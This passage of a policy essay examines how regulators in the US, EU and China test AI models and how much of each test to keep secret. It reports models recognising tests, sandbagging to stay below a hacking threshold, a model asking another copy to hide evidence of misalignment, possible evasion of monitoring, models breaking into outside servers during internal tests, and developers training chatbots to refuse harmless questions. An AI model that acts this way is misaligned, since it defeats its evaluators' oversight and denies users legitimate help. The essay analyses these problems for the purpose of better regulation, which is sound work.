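This is the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and carry on as usual. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which changing models' awareness shifted their safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. It cites another, on open reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. Anthropic found only modest effects in Sonnet 5. But in an experiment described by Longterm Wiki, suppressing a model's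 awareness raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Li and colleagues add that recognition can make a model look worse, if it misbehaves because it has realised that a simulation isn't real.

Some evaluators already consider the problem serious enough to withhold results. Anthropic did not publish its full results on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail or murder in extreme scenarios. It explained that the model had remarked on being in a test too often for the company to trust that its behaviour was representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined for the same reason to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned.

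With access to a model's internals, an evaluator can try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave that way, but an evaluator of a commercial model can't be sure that the adjustment has worked.

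Another remedy is to build tests from real conversations. The evaluator removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. Longterm Wiki reports that when OpenAI tested this way in December 2025, its models recognised the tests far less often, and the company found a fault in GPT-5.1 that had arisen in training. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in each conversation, traces of the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked real.

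Real conversations are also private, and few of them contain the rare, dangerous requests that a regulator worries about most. They belong to the developer, so it could remove the awkward ones. As one solution, the developer could commit to a large pool of conversations and to the model before the regulator chooses from the pool at random. The developer could still have trained the model on the whole pool, so the conversations should date from after the training.

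### Whistleblowers and penalties

A company that prepares a special model for the regulator needs employees to build it, and any of them could report it. Legal protection for whistleblowers can therefore help expose deception that no test would find. This protection is less useful if few people know about the special model or if the staff believe it is a legitimate safety measure.

Penalties matter because most of the technical checks will miss some cheating. If a company gains G by cheating and is caught with probability d, a penalty P deters it, on purely financial grounds, only if d × P is greater than G. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain. Repeating the check also helps. Ten independent checks, each with a 10% chance of detection, will catch a cheating company about 65% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend separate findings for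 breaking the rules and for deceiving the auditor, which would let a legislature punish deception even when the underlying violation is minor.

Neither measure deters a model that hides something from its own developer. The evidence may then have to come from the developer's records of how the model behaves in daily use. OpenAI gave METR (2026) such information about GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they could have learned to evade the monitoring. It considers it impossible to check for such evasion with traditional tests before release, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

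## How much of the test the regulator should publish

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game, but companies then don't know what they have to do to pass. A developer that can't find out what counts as a violation may break the rule by mistake, or may train its chatbot to refuse even harmless medical questions to be safe. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the regulator is testing for the right things or treating every company alike.

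The regulator doesn't have to publish everything or nothing. It can decide separately about five things.

| | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The standard: what counts as a failure, and how much failure is too much | Companies can't follow a rule they don't know | A developer can aim for the right side of the line and no further |
| The method: how the regulator runs and scores the test, and who sees the model | Experts can find mistakes, and companies can prepare | A developer can exploit a weakness in the scoring |
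| Sample questions | They show what the standard means in practice | They may resemble the real questions too closely |
| Live questions | Anyone can check them | Developers can train on them |
| Results | Customers can compare products, and voters can judge the regulator | They can show attackers where a model is weak, and each score reveals a little about the questions |

The case for keeping a threshold secret is much stronger for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests of behaviour. If a chatbot may give at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, a developer that works towards that number is doing what the regulator wants. But if a score of 60 on a hacking test brings extra duties, a developer that knows this has a reason to aim for 59, by sandbagging if necessary.

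### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has faced this choice for more than a decade. Every year it tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, and the results help determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses.

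The Fed has long published the scenario and each bank's results. The test uses each bank's loans and investments as of a set date, and the Fed releases the scenario only after that date, so a bank can't rearrange its holdings to suit the scenario. The Fed was more secretive about its models. In 2019 it began to publish fuller descriptions of them, along with the losses they predict on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it withheld the full details. It feared that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, and that if they all bought the same ones, a single shock could hit them all.

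Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). Banks game the test if the regulator reveals its model, but if the model is secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing.

A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose a bank could make 100 loans, of which 70 are good for the economy and 30 are too risky. The bank knows which are which, but the regulator's model makes mistakes. The bank gains g from a loan that passes the test and loses c on one that fails. If it thinks a loan will pass with probability p, it makes the loan when:

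p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (g + c)

If failing costs four times as much as passing gains, p has to be above 80%. The table shows which loans the bank makes.

| | Published model | Secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test, which passes 50 of the good loans and 5 of the bad | 50 good, 5 bad | None |
| Easier test, which passes 60 of the good loans and 8 of the bad | 60 good, 8 bad | 70 good, 0 bad |

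With a published model, the bank makes exactly the loans that pass, including the bad ones that the model wrongly passes. With a secret strict test, a good loan has only a 71% chance of passing, so the bank doesn't lend at all. The easier test raises that chance to 86%. The bank then makes all the good loans and still avoids the bad ones, which have a 27% chance of passing.

Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can correct over-caution by making a secret test easier. But they find that some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little harm. In the example, a bank that loses only a quarter as much from failing as it gains from passing will lend whenever p is above 20%. If the model is secret, the bank makes all 30 bad loans, and 22 of them fail the easier test. If the regulator published the model, the bank would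 make only the eight that pass.

A developer facing a secret safety test must similarly choose how cautious to make its model. If failing would delay a release by months, the developer may make the model refuse far more than the regulator intended. A developer that expects to profit whatever the regulator finds will be less cautious, and keeping the test secret will restrain it less.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models in full and asking for public comment on each year's scenarios and on major changes to the models. It argued that outsiders would help improve the test and that the public should be able to examine it. It was also under legal pressure from banking groups, which had sued in December 2024, arguing that models that set binding capital requirements should go through public comment like other rules. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the proposal, warned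 that banks would arrange their business to suit the models and that the test would become weaker and slower to change.

Barr's second worry has a precedent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant US mortgage companies, wrote its stress test into a published rule. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated its model of mortgage losses while the rule was in force, and that its house price scenario was too mild. The companies were still passing the test a few months before the government took them over in September 2008. Neglect probably did more damage than gaming. Still, a regulator that has to consult the public before every change will make fewer changes, which is a serious drawback for tests of AI models that improve within months.

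An AI regulator can copy the Fed's timing more easily than the Fed's models. It can do this by announcing each year's topics only after developers have committed to their weights.

### The White House's unpublished framework

In the United States, the main dispute about secrecy in AI testing concerns the rules of the test more than its questions. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies two tasks in June 2026, with 60 days to complete them:

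- **A classified benchmarking process.** It measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

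The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days later, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a Commerce Department directive led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within 90 minutes. The department relied on an export-control power it had never used on an AI model, and lifted the controls on 30 June. After this, a developer may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

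The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the three asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) without government interference, and that the White House agreed. On 4 August, officials showed the final text to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to an Axios *Scoop* of 9 September 2026, so even companies that have seen the rules rely partly on memory.

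Outsiders know only what has leaked. An earlier Axios *Scoop*, of 4 August 2026, says that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.

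Critics on the left and the right object that this favours large companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter of 9 September with 28 signatories, from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but want it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. Semafor reports a more immediate worry in the industry, that companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

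The largest developers had an information advantage because they could negotiate over a text their rivals haven't seen. It is less clear that the framework itself burdens small companies. It excludes open models, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. As Nolan (2026) explains in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, being outside the framework could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

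Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It is asking for the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal basis, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In September the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely redacted and revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

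On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order, which the government cites as the record covering legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

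The White House gave Semafor no reasons for the secrecy in August, so the grounds in this letter are the best available account of them. They are of uneven strength:

- **National security.** The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage". This exemption applies only to classified information. Yet in August a White House official, asked about the framework, told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official was wrong or the government classified the text later.
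- **Internal deliberation and legal advice.** This is a reasonable ground for withholding the draft order. It is a weak one for the finished framework, because the privilege generally protects the discussion before a decision and not the rule that comes out of it.
- **Confidential business information.** The partner names come from companies' customer lists. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also interest anyone who wanted to steal it.

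The government also relies on a 2015 law that protects shared information about cyber threats. The law could justify removing particular passages, but it is hard to see how it covers basic rules such as how a company applies for a review and who may use its model during the review.

### Who checks a test that outsiders cannot see

A well-protected secret test can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to measure. For example, a hacking test is invalid if models fail because they can't operate its unusual software, since an attacker could give the same model better tools.

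Public tests often have this problem. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Some 27% used material chosen for convenience, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The paper gives the example of mathematics questions borrowed from an exam that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

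The review doesn't cover secret government tests, which may be better or worse. But the experts could find these faults only because they could read the benchmarks. When NIST's secret face recognition data contained wrong labels, NIST had to find them itself.

Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the NSA also helps to build the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors. In June, US Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the instruction. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2,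 a Chinese open model released on 16 June, so publication may not have stopped altogether. But if CAISI publishes only on foreign models, Americans will not see its findings on the domestic models they use most.

Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to a security failure at OpenAI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Other developers could learn from both publications, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

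### Keeping the questions secret and the regulator accountable

The easiest remedy is to publish the standard and the method and keep only the questions secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI with banking, where it says it is critical that outside auditors understand how violations are defined. A regulator could publish the topics, the form of the questions, the scoring rules and a few samples written separately from the real questions. Companies could then prepare, and experts could criticise the design. Developers would also learn what to train for, so the regulator should reserve the right to include some unannounced kinds of question. For a test of dangerous abilities, it could keep the threshold secret and still publish who decides, by when, and what follows from the decision.

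Publishing the design won't reveal a badly written question or a wrong answer key. To find those, somebody independent has to read the live questions. Since 2012, a council of outside academics has advised the Fed on how it checks its stress test models. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under long-term government contracts, to act as assessors for the NSA's tests. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. But they do depend on government money, and the Defense Department, which would choose them, is also the NSA's parent department. A panel meant to criticise the NSA should include some people whom the department doesn't choose or pay.

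Each extra reviewer is also another person who could leak the test. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a given fault. The chance that at least one of three independent reviewers spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so a large panel adds little. If the regulator wants a wider range of experts, it can appoint 12 and give each a quarter of the questions. Each question still has three reviewers, but a dishonest reviewer can leak only a quarter of the test.

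The regulator can let others check its work by publishing questions after it retires them. School testing shows why this is worth doing. A 1979 New York law pushed American test companies to let candidates see old questions and answers. In 1981 Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong. The question asked how many faces remain exposed when two pyramids are glued together. The test makers had said seven, but the correct answer is five because some of the faces line up to form single surfaces. The company raised about 240,000 scores as a result.

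Delayed release has limits. It comes too late for a company that failed because of a faulty question, unless the regulator reopens the decision. Retired questions also show developers what the next ones may look like. Questions that contain expert knowledge about weapons should never become public, so the regulator has to rely on the panel for those.

A company that fails also needs a way to challenge the result. Banks can ask the Fed to reconsider the capital requirement that follows from a stress test. Goldman Sachs did so in 2024, and the Fed lowered the bank's requirement from 6.4% to 6.2%. For an AI model, the simplest challenge is a second test with new questions, but the outcome depends on the rule for combining the two results. The table assumes tests of 1,000 independent questions with a pass mark of 82%.

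| Rule | Chance that a model with a true score of 83% fails | Chance that a model with a true score of 80% passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 19% | 6% |
| After a fail, only the second test counts | 4% | 12% |
| After a fail, both tests count together | 7% | 7% |

If the second test replaces the first, most good models that failed the first time will pass, but the number of bad models that pass doubles. Counting all 2,000 answers together passes slightly fewer good models and prevents most of the increase in bad ones. Either method uses up another 1,000 questions, so the regulator should charge for retests or limit them.

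A retest won't help a company that believes the standard itself is wrong or that the scorers misjudged its answers. It needs to appeal to somebody who can see the disputed questions, and the regulator's earlier commitment to the test set can prove that those questions are the original ones. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person concerned, but may not reveal the evidence to them. A cleared technical expert could do the same for a developer by reading the questions the model got wrong, telling the appeal board which ones were unfair, and reporting only the outcome to the company.

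Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director's decision cannot appeal it under the order.

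## Government powers to test models in the EU, China and the United States

In the United States, testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but the EU and China can require it. The European Commission can demand almost any kind of access to a model, though only for certain purposes. Chinese authorities ask for much less access, but they routinely test chatbots before the public can use them.

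| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The developer writes one test, the authorities another | The federal testing centre, CAISI |
| Who runs it | The AI Office or its experts | The developer or a hired assessor runs the first, the authorities the second | CAISI |
| What the developer must open | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, possibly including the weights | Documents, its own question bank and a working service | Nothing, unless it has agreed to |
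| How the law protects its secrets | Officials and experts must keep them confidential, request only necessary data and delete it after use | Officials must keep them confidential | Federal employees who disclose them commit a crime |
| What follows failure or refusal | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines for refusing access | The service can't open to the public | No automatic penalty |

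### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model for two purposes. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after its Scientific Panel of outside experts has raised a formal alert. In both cases, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

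A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before sending one, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. There, the two sides can agree on a method, such as a secure enclave, before the Commission issues an order.

Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), entered into force on 10 August. Under its Article 2, the Commission can request:

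- access through an API, or from inside the company
- the source code and the weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the list is not exhaustive. This exceeds the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators, which covers activations and gradients but not weights.

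The main limit is that the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify asking for the weights to find out how often a public chatbot gives dangerous answers, but it would have a good case if it were looking for a backdoor. A developer could also argue that the regulation goes further than the Act because Article 92 doesn't name weights, but this would be difficult to win because the article's wording, "further appropriate technical means and tools", is broad.

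The Commission can get access to weights without receiving a copy of them. Its decision has to specify the technical means and conditions of access, so it could have its staff work on the developer's own machines or require both sides to use an enclave. The regulation permits these arrangements but doesn't require them. A developer worried about theft therefore has to argue for them to the Commission each time.

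The Commission can also set minimum speeds for queries. Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each to measure rare behaviour would take almost three and a half days at one answer a second, but 50 minutes at 100 answers a second. Without this power, a developer could comply with a request and still make a thorough test impossible by limiting the number of queries.

The rule that most directly protects the evaluator's secret lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer can therefore no longer insist on logging every request as a condition of API access, as in the third case of the mutual privacy problem. The rule also overrides the advice of Hurel and colleagues that developers review evaluators' queries for suspicious patterns.

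The Commission can't easily check that a developer has obeyed an order not to log the questions, just as it couldn't easily check a voluntary promise. But recording them would breach a legal order, which should deter a company with many employees who might report it. Switching off the logs also deprives the developer of evidence if one of the Commission's experts misuses a model that has no safeguards.

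### Who does the testing

The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counts more broadly and finds 40 people working on AI safety. A frontier developer can assign more people than that to its own safety tests, so the Commission will probably rely on outside experts.

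To test models, the European Commission can choose independent experts through an open call, a standing list or the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It can also directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts in June. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and all have signed confidentiality declarations.

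When judging an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned by working with developers. The Commission would have to decide, for example, whether the free API credits that AVERI accepts from developers count as shared resources.

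A developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard prevents a developer from delaying a test by challenging one expert after another. It also means that a developer with a reasonable but unproven suspicion about an expert may have to give that expert access to its model.

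Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's information security. Experts must also protect the sensitive information they receive through the appointment, including the Commission's questions and the developer's model. They need to be independent only during the appointment, so an evaluator who has read the secret questions could join a developer soon afterwards. The EU treaties' duty of secrecy continues after the job ends, but it is hard to prove that a new employee's suggestions about training came from a test they once ran. The regulation has stricter rules on later employment for the outside lawyers and experts that a developer hires to defend it. If they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

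### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a proprietary model easily meet all three conditions. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that a large collection of text from public sources fits the definition less well, so a developer's claim that its training data is secret may be weaker.

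Trade-secret law mainly stops people from acquiring, using or disclosing a secret unlawfully, and it allows disclosure that EU law requires. A developer therefore can't refuse an Article 92 request just because its weights are a trade secret, but that status affects how much the Commission may ask for and what it may do with the weights.

Article 78 of the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. They must secure the data properly and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, so those regulators may also learn what EU authorities find when a developer gives them access to its model.

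The duty to delete data conflicts with one of the best reasons for obtaining a copy of the weights, which is to repeat the test on the same model a year later. The Commission could ease this conflict by deleting the weights and keeping a hash of them as a commitment. If it needed to test the model again, it could use the hash to check that the developer had supplied the same weights.

Article 78 also requires confidentiality to protect "inspections, investigations or audits". This gives the Commission a legal reason to keep its own questions secret, although the article was probably written mainly to protect companies' secrets.

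In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a company can't decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is justified. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited its trade secrets. The Court held that the company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy, case by case.

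The ruling interprets the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so it doesn't directly govern tests of AI models. Margoni and King argue that its reasoning applies wherever fundamental rights are at stake. Under their approach, the company has to justify its claim to secrecy, an authority decides, and a court can review the reasons. That procedure adds little to Article 92, because the Commission is already the authority that receives the information. It would matter more if a customer or a copyright holder asked to see the documents behind a test and the developer marked them all confidential.

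Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, objects that the Act's "strictly necessary" standard burdens regulators while companies can invoke secrecy with little evidence, and that the Act has no procedure for secure access. For general-purpose models, Regulation 2026/1755 answers much of this criticism. The Commission can specify how it will get access, and in formal proceedings it can make a company substantiate its secrecy claims document by document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. But nobody has defined "strictly necessary", and a developer could delay a test by disputing the standard in court. The regulation also doesn't cover systems such as hiring tools, which national authorities supervise.

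### After a European test

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a pass mark. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn from the market. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

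*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can do so if the developer breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to a model, or gives misleading answers to a request for information. A refusal, unlike secret cheating, is certain to be discovered, so a developer can compare the fine directly with what it would lose by giving access to the model. For most developers, the possibility of losing the European market should matter more than the fine.

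Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The March draft would have allowed as little as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Even 21 days is short for a company that needs to reproduce a complicated test.

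It is unclear whether the developer could examine the questions its model got wrong. Under the regulation, outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer can see unredacted documents in the Commission's file if they don't pass the contents on, much like the cleared expert who reads a secret test on a developer's behalf. But the file excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a test suite is one. If it is, the Commission could decide how much of the test to disclose as proof. Letting the outside experts read the disputed questions would be fairer, and only a few more people would see the questions.

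### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It started by requesting information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They cover, among other things, how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they offer to outside evaluators, and what they do with those evaluators' recommendations (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). The answers could help the Commission decide what counts as "appropriate" access under the Code of Practice.

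During their companies' own tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was investigating these incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

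On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The case has therefore not yet tested the Commission's power to demand access to a model.

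It may instead test when that power begins. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. If the exemption applies, the Commission might have to wait for a model's release before it could demand a test, and by then customers would already have access to any dangerous ability the test found.

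### China's two tests

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These requirements cover most public chatbots. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model usually has to complete a simpler registration.

The developer runs the first test itself or hires an assessor. The main reference, previously a 2024 technical document, is now the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, ranging from undermining state power to discrimination, violations of business secrets and unreliable answers in areas such as medicine. The developer must write and maintain three banks of questions and draw a random sample from each.

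| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank tests for excessive caution. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture, on which a cautious developer might train its chatbot to refuse every question. A regulator elsewhere could use the same method to stop developers from passing a safety test by making their chatbots useless for medical questions.

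The pass marks are loose by the standards of a test for dangerous information. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. The developer wrote the questions, so it can train on them. If it runs the test itself, it can also draw another sample after a bad result. If a model refuses 465 of the 500 questions it should refuse (93%), one sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of reaching the 95% pass mark. With ten samples, the chance that at least one reaches it is almost one in four.

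The test by the authorities is harder to prepare for because they use their own questions and don't publish them. The developer sends its security assessment, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and question bank to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there question the service themselves, and the national office then tests it again. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested one company's model in the company's conference room. An employee said the company failed the first time for no clear reason, asked competitors for advice, and passed the second time after months of guessing and adjusting.

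That account shows the drawback of a secret standard, since the company had to guess both the rule and the questions. The published standard helps, but a model can meet all its numerical requirements and still fail the official test.

The filing has one advantage that other regulators could copy. Officials read the developer's question bank, so they know what the developer has practised and can choose different kinds of question. The developer reveals a secret, but one much less valuable than its weights, which are not among the standard filing documents.

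Under China's Interim Measures, a developer under inspection must also explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and provide any technical support the inspectors need. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but the measures have no detailed rules like the EU's on independent experts, access to the file or logging. A developer must therefore rely mostly on the officials' discretion to protect its secrets.

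In China, a service that fails the test can't open to the public until it passes. If a service already in use breaks the rules, the authorities can warn the provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also penalize the provider under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. These powers give the test more immediate force than the EU's, but much of it measures political conformity, so a Chinese approval is weak evidence that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

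### Voluntary tests in the United States

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive access to their major new models before and after release, and to do joint research on evaluating and reducing the models' risks. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security.

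CAISI writes and runs its own tests, but they are not always secret. When the institute and AISI examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, the American hacking test used 40 publicly available challenges. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. Developers could have trained on those challenges, so the improvement is weaker evidence of skill than it would be on unpublished ones.

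Voluntary access can still lead to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had strong reasons to cooperate, because the flaws endangered its customers and CAISI's discovery didn't threaten the product's release. Cooperation is harder to rely on when a finding could stop a launch.

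Developers' secrets have some legal protection beyond the agreements. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold such information. Neither law would keep an intruder from stealing a model's weights, so a developer asked to supply them would still want technical safeguards.

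CAISI can't compel a company to take part in testing, and it can't block a model that fails. But the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that the Commerce Department has other powers it may try to use. CAISI is part of the same department, so a developer might hesitate to show it a weakness that could prompt an export order.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace this voluntary arrangement, none of which is law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how closely the evaluator would work with the developer and what the test results would determine.

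- The **FRONTIER Act**, by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model, but a developer wouldn't have a binding standard to work towards beforehand. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its methods.
- The **MONITOR Act**, by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is closest to China's system in its timing. A single result could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so developers would have a strong reason to submit several versions or train for the test. The regulator would need limits on attempts and a reserve of unused questions.
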